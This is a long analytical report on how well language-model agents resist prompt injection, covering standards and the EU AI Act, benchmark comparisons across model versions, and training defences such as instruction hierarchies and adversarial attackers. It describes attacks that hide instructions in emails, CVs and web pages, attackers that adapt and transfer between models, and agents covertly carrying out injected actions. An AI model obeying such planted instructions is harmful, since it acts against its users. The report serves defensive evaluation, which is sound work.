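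ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to assess risks, set criteria for testing its systems and oversee its suppliers, but the company chooses the criteria. A company could therefore comply while using a model against which 5% of attacks succeed, as long as it had assessed and accepted the risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more detailed, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, including model security. It divides responsibilities among model providers, application providers and others. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no pass mark for resistance to injection.

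The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members sell models, so they have a commercial interest in how buyers choose them. Its June 2026 brief lists the model as one of the layers that determine an agent's risk, along with guardrails, external tools and the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it access to those tools). The brief assigns training against attacks to developers. It assigns sandboxing, minimal permissions, monitoring, validation of inputs and outputs, and audit logs to deployers, but does not recommend that they buy a stronger model.

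The Forum's members sell models, but it does not recommend their best ones. Its division of labour also suits them, because it leaves deployers to contain failures that start in the members' products. For an email agent, the Forum suggests accepting messages only from trusted senders, limiting access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. It acknowledges that deterministic controls alone may not strike the desired balance between security and usefulness, so developers may add probabilistic ones such as classifiers. A more robust model would also help with that balance.

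### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the documents above, the AI Act is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. These systems must also withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article does not mention prompt injection by name, but text that hijacks an agent alters its outputs and use.

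"High-risk" covers a limited set of uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of regulated products. An ordinary office mail assistant would not normally qualify. A recruiter's tool that scores CVs would, as in David C's example, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For the recruiter's tool, this is usually the company selling it. The maker of the underlying language model has separate duties, and an employer who only uses the tool must follow its instructions, monitor it and arrange human oversight. But an employer who builds a CV-screening agent on a rented model for its own use becomes the provider. It must then achieve the appropriate level of robustness for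 the whole system, including a model it did not train. Choosing a robust model would be one way to do this, but Article 15 does not require or mention it.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

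Before then, somebody has to decide what "appropriate" means for a system that reads strangers' text. The Act leaves much of this to technical standards, and a provider who follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. OWASP says its 384-page *AI Exchange* shaped the draft security standard for the Act. The Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested it, so buyers will see a declared level even if no law or standard sets a minimum.

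### The documents compared

| Document | On choosing a more robust model | Main measures outside the model | Numeric threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language model list | Not a listed measure; assume the model will be fooled | Limited tools and permissions, human approval | None |
| OWASP, agent list | Focuses on the agent's autonomy and access | Least agency, least privilege, oversight | None |
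| NCSC post by David C | Silent | Deterministic limits on actions, logging | None |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Silent; robust training is a developer's measure | Designs that assume injection is possible | None |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | No ranking of models | Cybersecurity outcomes, methods left open | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Silent; alignment is a step in training | Agent permissions, human approval | None |
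| ETSI TS 104 223 | Use of a poorly secured model needs justification | Minimal permissions, testing, monitoring | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the organisation's own criteria | Risk management, supplier oversight | None |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Model security is one of 18 domains | Access, logging and supply-chain controls | None |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | The model is one layer; no advice to pick a stronger one | Sandboxing, least privilege, confirmation | None |
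| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Silent; the whole system must be robust | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks | None; an "appropriate" level |

### Why "a strong enough model" is hard to specify

A requirement is useful only if two competent testers would agree on whether a system meets it. "Outgoing mail shall go only to addresses on this list" easily passes that test. So does CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum cites as giving deterministic guarantees. CaMeL turns the user's request into code in a restricted language, and a separate interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules on its use. An auditor can inspect those rules without knowing how easily the model can be deceived.

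If a standard instead required a model to resist at least 99.9% of prompt injections, testers would first have to agree on which injections to use. The standard would also have to fix the task, the tools, the reasoning setting, the vendor safeguards and the number of tries an attacker gets. In Anthropic's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 without added safeguards succeeded over four times as often when the model browsed the web as when it wrote code, though extended reasoning was on only for the coding tests. Even with those conditions fixed, the figure would describe only one set of attacks. Respan, which sells such tests, writes that a resistance rate "summarizes one run against one scope with one budget".

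The test also has to be large. If each attack has an independent chance *p* of success, the probability that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, exactly at the limit, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attacks would all fail. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 attacks with no successes, and for 0.01% about 30,000.

Running 3,000 attacks would cost about $240 in model fees, at the roughly eight cents per email that Irarrázaval paid in the OpenClaw challenge. Finding 3,000 attacks worth running is harder. The 3,000 figure assumes that the test attacks are a fair sample of the ones the agent will meet, but a real attacker who finds one wording that works will send it to everybody. A fixed public list would make results comparable, but developers could train against it and attackers could avoid it. If testers revise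 their attacks for each model, the result reflects their skill as well as the model's weakness. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security issues still lack standardised benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing.

A list of approved models would avoid the measurement problem but would soon be out of date. OpenClaw's developers recommended only one model by name and dropped it within months. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its first high-risk duties now begin in December 2027, several model generations later. A rule such as "use the latest generation" is easier to maintain, but it selects models by release date rather than resistance to attack.

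Finally, no single attack success rate is acceptable for every agent. A company might accept 1% for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check, but reject 0.01% for one that can move money. This is probably the best reason for the official documents to start with permissions, since a deployer can't say how robust a model needs to be without first deciding what the model will be allowed to do.

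### The case for setting a number anyway

The differences between models are too large for standards to ignore. Two companies could follow every measure in OWASP's 2025 entry equally well, yet attacks could succeed seventeen times as often against one company's model as against the other's. That is the gap between the best and worst models in the competition that OpenClaw's developers cite. Limits outside the model don't fully make up for this difference. For example, the mail server lets through phishing links sent to colleagues, so the model is one of the few defenses against them.

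Security standards already set maximum error rates for components that sometimes fail. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63B, allow a fingerprint or face reader only if it wrongly accepts a stranger no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. NIST also requires a physical device and limits the number of failed tries, much as a careful deployer would combine a robust model with restricted permissions. The comparison is imperfect because the false-match test uses strangers who aren't trying to deceive the reader, while injections are written to deceive the model. An effective injection may also work on every assistant that runs the same model, whereas a fake fingerprint gets an attacker into only one person's account.

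A more workable requirement would leave the number blank and tie it to what the agent can do. SP 800-53 requires a limit on failed logins but lets each organisation set the figure. A similar rule for the mail assistant might allow an agent to read outside mail and send messages without approval only if its model version has allowed no more than a stated number of successes in a stated number of attacks. The company would run the attacks against its own configuration, let the testers revise them as they learned, and repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the standing instructions changed. If the model failed, the company could switch to a better one or require approval before the assistant sends anything.

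An auditor could check all of this from the records. The rule would not prove that the assistant is safe from untested attacks, and a company could enter a generous number. But the company would have to record that number next to the permissions it is supposed to justify.

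## Are stronger models harder to hijack?

Before a company can write such a number into its rules, it has to pick a model to test. Testing every candidate takes time and money, so it would help if something on the vendor's price list, such as the tier or version number, predicted resistance to injection. Comparisons of many models since 2025 strongly support the claim that the best current models resist injection better than old and small ones. They only weakly support the claim that resistance rises with general capability across vendors, and they contradict the claim that a newer version is always safer.

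### An early answer from 2025

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in a public contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated deployments, and participants tried to make them break each deployment's rules. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Participants repeatedly got every model to engage in every kind of harmful behaviour tested.

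The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one try per behaviour, the attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. After ten tries, the share approached 100% for most models.

The organisers compared attack success with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that more capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, though there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all.

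However, the contest mixed two kinds of attack. Some participants typed instructions directly to the agent, often to get prohibited content, which partly tests whether a model refuses misuse. Others planted instructions in data that the agent read. Measured per user session, planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

### Capability across vendors

A later Gray Swan competition, the one OpenClaw's developers cite, tested only indirect injection, the kind of attack the mail assistant faces. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models by hiding text in emails, files and web pages that an agent was about to read. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of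 it. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers rarely have. The organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters, so the results are for the models alone.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including the many that participants never submitted for judging. Across all models tested, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

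Dziemian and colleagues compared the 13 rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same science questions. Higher-scoring models tended to suffer fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of *r* = −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPQA scores accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation between models (*r*² ≈ 0.1). The *p*-value was 0.3, so if capability and robustness were unrelated, samples of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

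A correlation of −0.31 across 13 models is too imprecise to rule out an effect of capability. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is consistent with anything from a strong protective effect to a mildly harmful one. In a sample this small, a correlation has to lie beyond about ±0.55 to be statistically significant, and a study would need around 80 models to detect a true value of −0.31 reliably. The effective sample is smaller than 13, because models from one company share training methods and tend to behave alike. Most of the 13 were also large, recent models, and a narrow range of capability makes any link harder to see. GPQA measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, which may have little to do with noticing an instruction hidden in an email.

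GPQA scores were a poor guide for choosing among these models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

Within families, capability seemed to predict robustness better. Claude's stronger tiers did better than its weaker ones, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. OpenClaw's summary reports this pattern accurately, but omits that the link was weak across all 13 models and that the paper concluded a model's family and training matter more than raw capability. A reader could easily conclude that any vendor's top tier is a safe choice, when the figures at most support picking the top tier after picking the vendor.

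Even that is tentative, since Dziemian and colleagues write only that capability "might correlate with robustness" within families. Their Claude comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because Haiku 4.5 ran with extended reasoning and the two stronger models ran without it.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same correlation using a different measure of capability. It tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in the files, settings and program output that the agent encountered. In 26,220 runs without defences, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% across models. Its correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, was −0.28. The accompanying chart omits three models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were two of the best at the command-line tasks.

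The newest comparison is more favourable to strong models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from November 2026, covers 22 models doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The rates are shares of test cases, and the published percentages all look like fractions of 210. PromptArmor labels them *k* = 5, which normally means a case counts as a success if at least one of five attempts works.

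Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5. The highest rate was 91.4%, against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor marks five of the 22 models as frontier models, and all five were among the six with the lowest attack success rates.

Further down the list, tier and size explain much less. Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, had a rate of 22.4%, against 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's Flash and Pro models had nearly the same rates, at 49.5% and 51.4%. Reflection's 501-billion-parameter Beam had a rate of 72.9%, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had 30.0%.

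GPT-5.6 Sol also resists misuse much better than injection. FAR.AI, a research organisation, looked for general-purpose ways to make it help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found none that would cost an attacker less than an estimated $14,000.

Rankings across vendors also depend on which models the attacks were developed against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 85 recorded agent sessions. It warns that comparisons between models need caution because Shade was trained against Claude models. An attacker trained this way may miss weaknesses peculiar to another company's model. A fair comparison has to change only the model, while still letting the attacker adapt. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents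 a method that does this, drawn from a study of 14 models.

Across vendors, more capable models probably do tend to be more robust. Results from the 2025 contest, the 2026 competition and INFUSE all tend to support this, and the leaders on FrontierBreach are among the strongest models on sale. This may be because leading companies also spend heavily on training against attacks. The link is too weak for a deployer to choose a model by its general benchmark scores.

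### Attacks that work on more than one model

Attackers can reuse attacks that worked on one model against others. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model and reran them on all 13 models, including those they had already beaten, and on two more. The researchers didn't run the computer-use attacks on models that can't process images. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. Both rates are far higher than in the competition because the set excludes attacks that had failed on every model.

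The attacks that had beaten robust models were the most likely to work on other models. In the set, 44 attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

This gives a robust model an advantage that its average rate doesn't capture. An attacker can practise on a downloaded model unnoticed, as often as they like, but what works there will rarely work on Opus 4.5. They have to practise on Opus itself, where every try costs money and passes through somebody else's servers. But an attack that does beat the strongest model threatens users of nearly all the others. One group of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

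Using two models, so that one can check or replace the other, gives less protection than their separate attack success rates imply. In the 2025 contest, models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker revised its attacks separately for each of seven web-browsing agents and eventually beat all seven on 284 of 1,024 tasks (27.73%). These results suggest that multiplying two models' rates would underestimate how often both fail, because that calculation assumes their failures are independent.

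### Weak models that look safe

An attack can fail because the model resists it or because the model isn't capable enough to carry it out. To leak a file, an agent has to reach the malicious text, understand the instructions and follow them successfully. A weak model may fail at any of these steps, and each failure looks like good security in the results.

In INFUSE, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three, with 1,599 runs each. On their own, these figures would favour the smallest model, contrary to OpenClaw's advice, but Nano was much worse at the work. Without any attack, an AI judge found that it completed 65.0% of the tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. On automated tests of the finished work, the figures were 21.2% and 62.5%.

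Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the user's request. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. GPT-5.4 was just as good at the tasks, but the judge found successful attacks about half as often, so competence didn't make such compliance inevitable. Software checks for traces of the attack showed a smaller gap, with 19.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.8% for GPT-5.

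A low hijacking rate can be misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, had a better-than-average rate of 16.8% in INFUSE, but it completed only 17.5% of the ordinary tasks. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) used an attack that was much easier for the model to follow, since it only had to abandon its task and print a marker chosen by the attacker. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 97% of trials in the more exposed of two setups. Its low rate in INFUSE is therefore probably due more to its inability to carry out the attacker's instructions than to resistance.

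Limits on testing can have the same effect. The lowest rate in INFUSE was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a spending cap had cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking that figure as evidence of robustness.

The problem also occurs with real injections that people have published. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. They sampled 100 of these and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, each in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models had no tools, so the test measured only whether they followed the injected instructions instead of summarising the page.

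| Model group | Runs | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source models | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Many of the errors happened because the page was too long for the model. The error rate was 20.3% when models received a page's full code and 25.8% when they received the server's raw response, but only 0.7% when they received plain text. Excluding the failed runs raises the share of injections that small models followed from 4.2% to about 5.0%. The plain-text results give a cleaner comparison because almost every run finished. In those runs, small models followed 8.0% of the injections, and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

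These injections were mostly crude, and 99% of them simply tried to override the task. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

One remedy is to publish a model's success rate on ordinary tasks next to its attack rate, as *INFUSE* does, so that readers can discount a low attack rate from a model that rarely finishes anything. Another is to start the test at the moment of the attack. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) does this with "threat snapshots", which isolate the point in an agent's work where the model meets the attack, and builds its benchmark from 194,331 crowdsourced attacks. The 2026 competition similarly placed each model partway through a conversation, with the malicious text as the next thing to read. In such tests a model can't score well by failing before it reaches the attack, though it may still lack the skill to do what the attacker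 wants.

Results from one agent may not carry over to another that runs the same model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple agent and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The models that were easiest to attack in the simple agent weren't always the ones whose failures recurred in the commercial agents, so a ranking of models may change with the software around them.

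### Old and small models against the best current ones

With those cautions, the gap between the best current models and old or small ones is still wide. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models write industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and inspection reports. They put malicious instructions either in the source document or at the end of the request. Over 3,000 trials, attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 55.8% against GPT-4o, and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet. (The paper calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in its methods and Sonnet 5 in its results.)

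The advantage was smaller for attacks that replaced true information with false. These succeeded in 45% of trials against Claude Sonnet and in all trials against GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that the model is less likely to treat such a request as suspicious because it looks like an ordinary correction.

A small model can be hard to hijack with fixed attacks. In Rashidi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 never printed the attacker's marker in 672 trials. *BrowseSafe++* shows how misleading such a result can be. Its attacker started with an existing injection and revised it after each failure, making up to 64 attempts per task. The table covers four of the seven agents and gives rates as shares of tasks. The last column includes only attacks meant to change something in an application rather than slant the agent's answer.

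| Model behind the agent | Original attack | After revision | After revision, changing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

On the original attacks, Haiku 4.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5. After revision, the attacks succeeded against Haiku on more than twice as many tasks, and on more than seven times as many when the aim was to change something. Attacks of that second kind matter most for the mail assistant, because a message it sends could do its owner more harm than a slanted summary.

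OpenClaw's advice to keep old and small models away from tools and strangers' mail is therefore generally sound. But a high tier doesn't guarantee resistance, as the results for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's browsing tests and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *BrowseSafe++* show. The remaining risk also depends on how persistent the attacker is. Even against Sonnet 5, the most robust of the seven browsing agents, attacks succeeded on nearly a third of the tasks.

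### Newer versions

FrontierBreach includes several pairs of older and newer models from the same company. All of them ran at medium reasoning effort.

| Company | Older model | Newer model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% | −58.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% | −25.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% | −23.4 |
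| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% | −5.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% | −1.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% | +18.6 |

Three of the six upgrades brought large improvements. The changes for Alibaba and Z.ai are too small to mean much, since PromptArmor gives margins of error of 6 to 7 points for each of those models. Moonshot's upgrade made its result 18.6 points worse, which is well beyond the margins of error. Judging by the model names, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot seem to have changed product line as well as version, so their rows don't isolate the effect of a newer release. A customer who moved to the latest model would have made both changes too.

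In other tests, too, some newer models were hijacked more often than their predecessors. In Rashidi's more exposed setup, the hijack worked on GPT-4o mini in 68% of trials and on the newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded in 17.6% of runs against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 41.9% against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some of that increase may be due to the newer model's greater competence, since it also completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 67.5%. Even so, a deployer who upgraded for that competence would also get an agent more likely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

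*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports that, with no defences, attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models completed about 98% or 99% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, so competence can't explain the improvement, and the newer model seems to have been better at resisting attacks.

Google's models also improved, but the evidence is less clear. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these attacks had been written for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of attacks may explain part of the drop. By November, though, Google had gone from making the competition's most vulnerable model to holding the top two places on FrontierBreach, so a vendor's reputation from six months ago may be a poor guide to its current models.

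In May 2026, the security company Alice published a benchmark that tested eight models in hostile business scenarios. The average model failed at least once in about three-quarters of them. When Alice ran the same scenarios on the providers' newer versions, some did better than their predecessors and others did worse.

Upgrades seem to make models harder to hijack more often than they make them easier to hijack, and staying on a very old model is usually unwise. But a deployer can't tell from the version number whether an upgrade will help or hurt, and some upgrades make models much easier to hijack.

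A change of settings can matter as much as a change of version. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, which covers multi-turn conversational attacks on 15 closed models, turning on reasoning cut the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. For indirect injection, the only comparable figure in the 2026 competition shows a much smaller effect, with transferred attacks succeeding against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Still, a company that upgrades its mail assistant and turns down the reasoning to save money has made two changes, and should test them together.

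## Why do some models resist injection better than others?

Greater capability can make a model more or less resistant to injection. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's, but if it also understands text better, it is more likely to recognize that a command in the middle of an email did not come from its user. Which effect is stronger seems to depend mostly on how the developer trained the model to treat such commands.

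### Capable enough to obey

In early studies, the harmful effect of capability seemed stronger. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) report in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* on experiments from 2022, when few developers trained models against injection. They put hostile text into the user's part of ordinary prompts, such as requests to correct grammar, and counted how often the model dropped its task and printed the attacker's phrase. GPT-2 did so 7.85% of the time and Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, 24.28%. GPT-2 usually wrote something related to the hostile instruction without carrying it out. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that a model must be "smart enough" to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can hijack it.

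They also concluded that larger models are more vulnerable, but their results support this only weakly. Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested, printed the phrase 26% of the time, slightly more often than Davinci. The clear difference was between the GPT-3 models, which could follow instructions, and GPT-2, which barely could.

*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) found that models that wrote better summaries of product reviews were easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded 10% to 25% of the time against three small models trained only to summarise, and every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose summaries scored highest. The quality scores favoured GPT-3.5 because they measured overlap with reference summaries it had written. GPT-3.5 was also the only one of the four trained to follow instructions in general, which probably explains its vulnerability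 better than the quality of its summaries does.

Newer models are much better at spotting injections, but noticing one isn't enough to resist it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the written reasoning of simulated banking agents in situations where the same agent sometimes obeyed an injection and sometimes resisted it. The agents discussed the injected instruction in most of the runs where they obeyed it and in nearly half of those where they resisted. In one case, the agent read the instruction correctly but mistook it for a note from its user.

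### Ranking messages by trust

Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions according to who sent them. OpenAI's ranking, which it calls an instruction hierarchy, puts system messages, which OpenAI writes, first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's, and finally the output of tools, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer has told the model not to give answers away, and a student asks for just the answer to an equation. A model that follows the ranking helps the student factor the equation instead.

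Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a procedure. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower-ranking message can therefore narrow the choice of responses but never overrule a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule leaves a gap for agents. An email asking the mail assistant to forward some files doesn't conflict with the user's request to "summarise my inbox", because the assistant could do both. In command-line tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often carried out both the user's request and the injected instruction. To close the gap, a higher-ranking message has to forbid acting on instructions found in emails, or the model has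 to learn that tool output has no authority.

Guo and colleagues trained the ranking into GPT-5-Mini using a set of short conversations they built. Each contains a high-ranking instruction and a space for a lower-ranking message meant to make the model break that instruction. During training, a second model drafts that message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. GPT-5-Mini then answers several times, a small program checks each answer against the high-ranking instruction, and the training makes passing answers more likely.

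The high-ranking instructions are deliberately easy, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'". If they were hard, the model might fail because it misunderstood them, and the training would correct the wrong fault. A program grades the responses because a language model judge makes mistakes that the trained model could learn to exploit.

OpenAI calls the resulting internal model GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
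|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance on OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Science questions answered correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Chat comparisons won against OpenAI's older o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

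The training conversations were about things like secret PINs and banned words, so the jump on the internal injection test suggests that the model learned something general about rank. However, that test uses a fixed list of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker specifically against GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The human attackers, 127 paid remote workers, could also revise their attempts. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, instead of 33, and still succeeded less often. But they typed direct attacks, which are less of a concern for the mail assistant's employer.

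The last two rows of the table show where the trained model got worse. OpenAI lists both drops under the heading "No capability regressions", although a customer might notice a model that loses more chat comparisons. Needless refusals could have been a bigger problem. A model can score well on security by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so the training set includes harmless requests that look forbidden. When Guo and colleagues left these out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have preferred the resulting model. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

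### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Developers used to rely on attacks written by people or by models they had merely prompted to attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that these sets of attacks are too small, and that models quickly learn to resist their particular patterns while staying vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

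OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. The attacker edits a limited part of what a defender reads, such as one email or one web page, and earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, which give the defenders harder training material. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

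OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a recreation of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, compared with 13% for humans. In the same setting, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues also kept the strongest attacks and all coding agents out of GPT-5.6's injection training, then tested the model on them. Its average resistance on these and other held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The post claims that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but the held-out results are better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

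OpenAI reports that this training left the model's normal capabilities unaffected and did not make it refuse legitimate requests.

An attacker from outside OpenAI did much better. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained their own attacker and tried ten injections in each of 560 test cases. At least one succeeded in 45.0% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra and in 93.8% against GPT-5.6-Luna. On single attempts, the rates were 18.3% and 69.6%. OpenAI's post gives figures for a different version, Sol, so the results don't contradict each other. But although Luna and Terra share a version number, a single attempt was almost four times as likely to succeed against Luna. Two older attack tools that Yin and colleagues trained directly against the same models never succeeded, so a buyer who saw only those tests would have thought the two models equally safe.

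### When more attacks teach less

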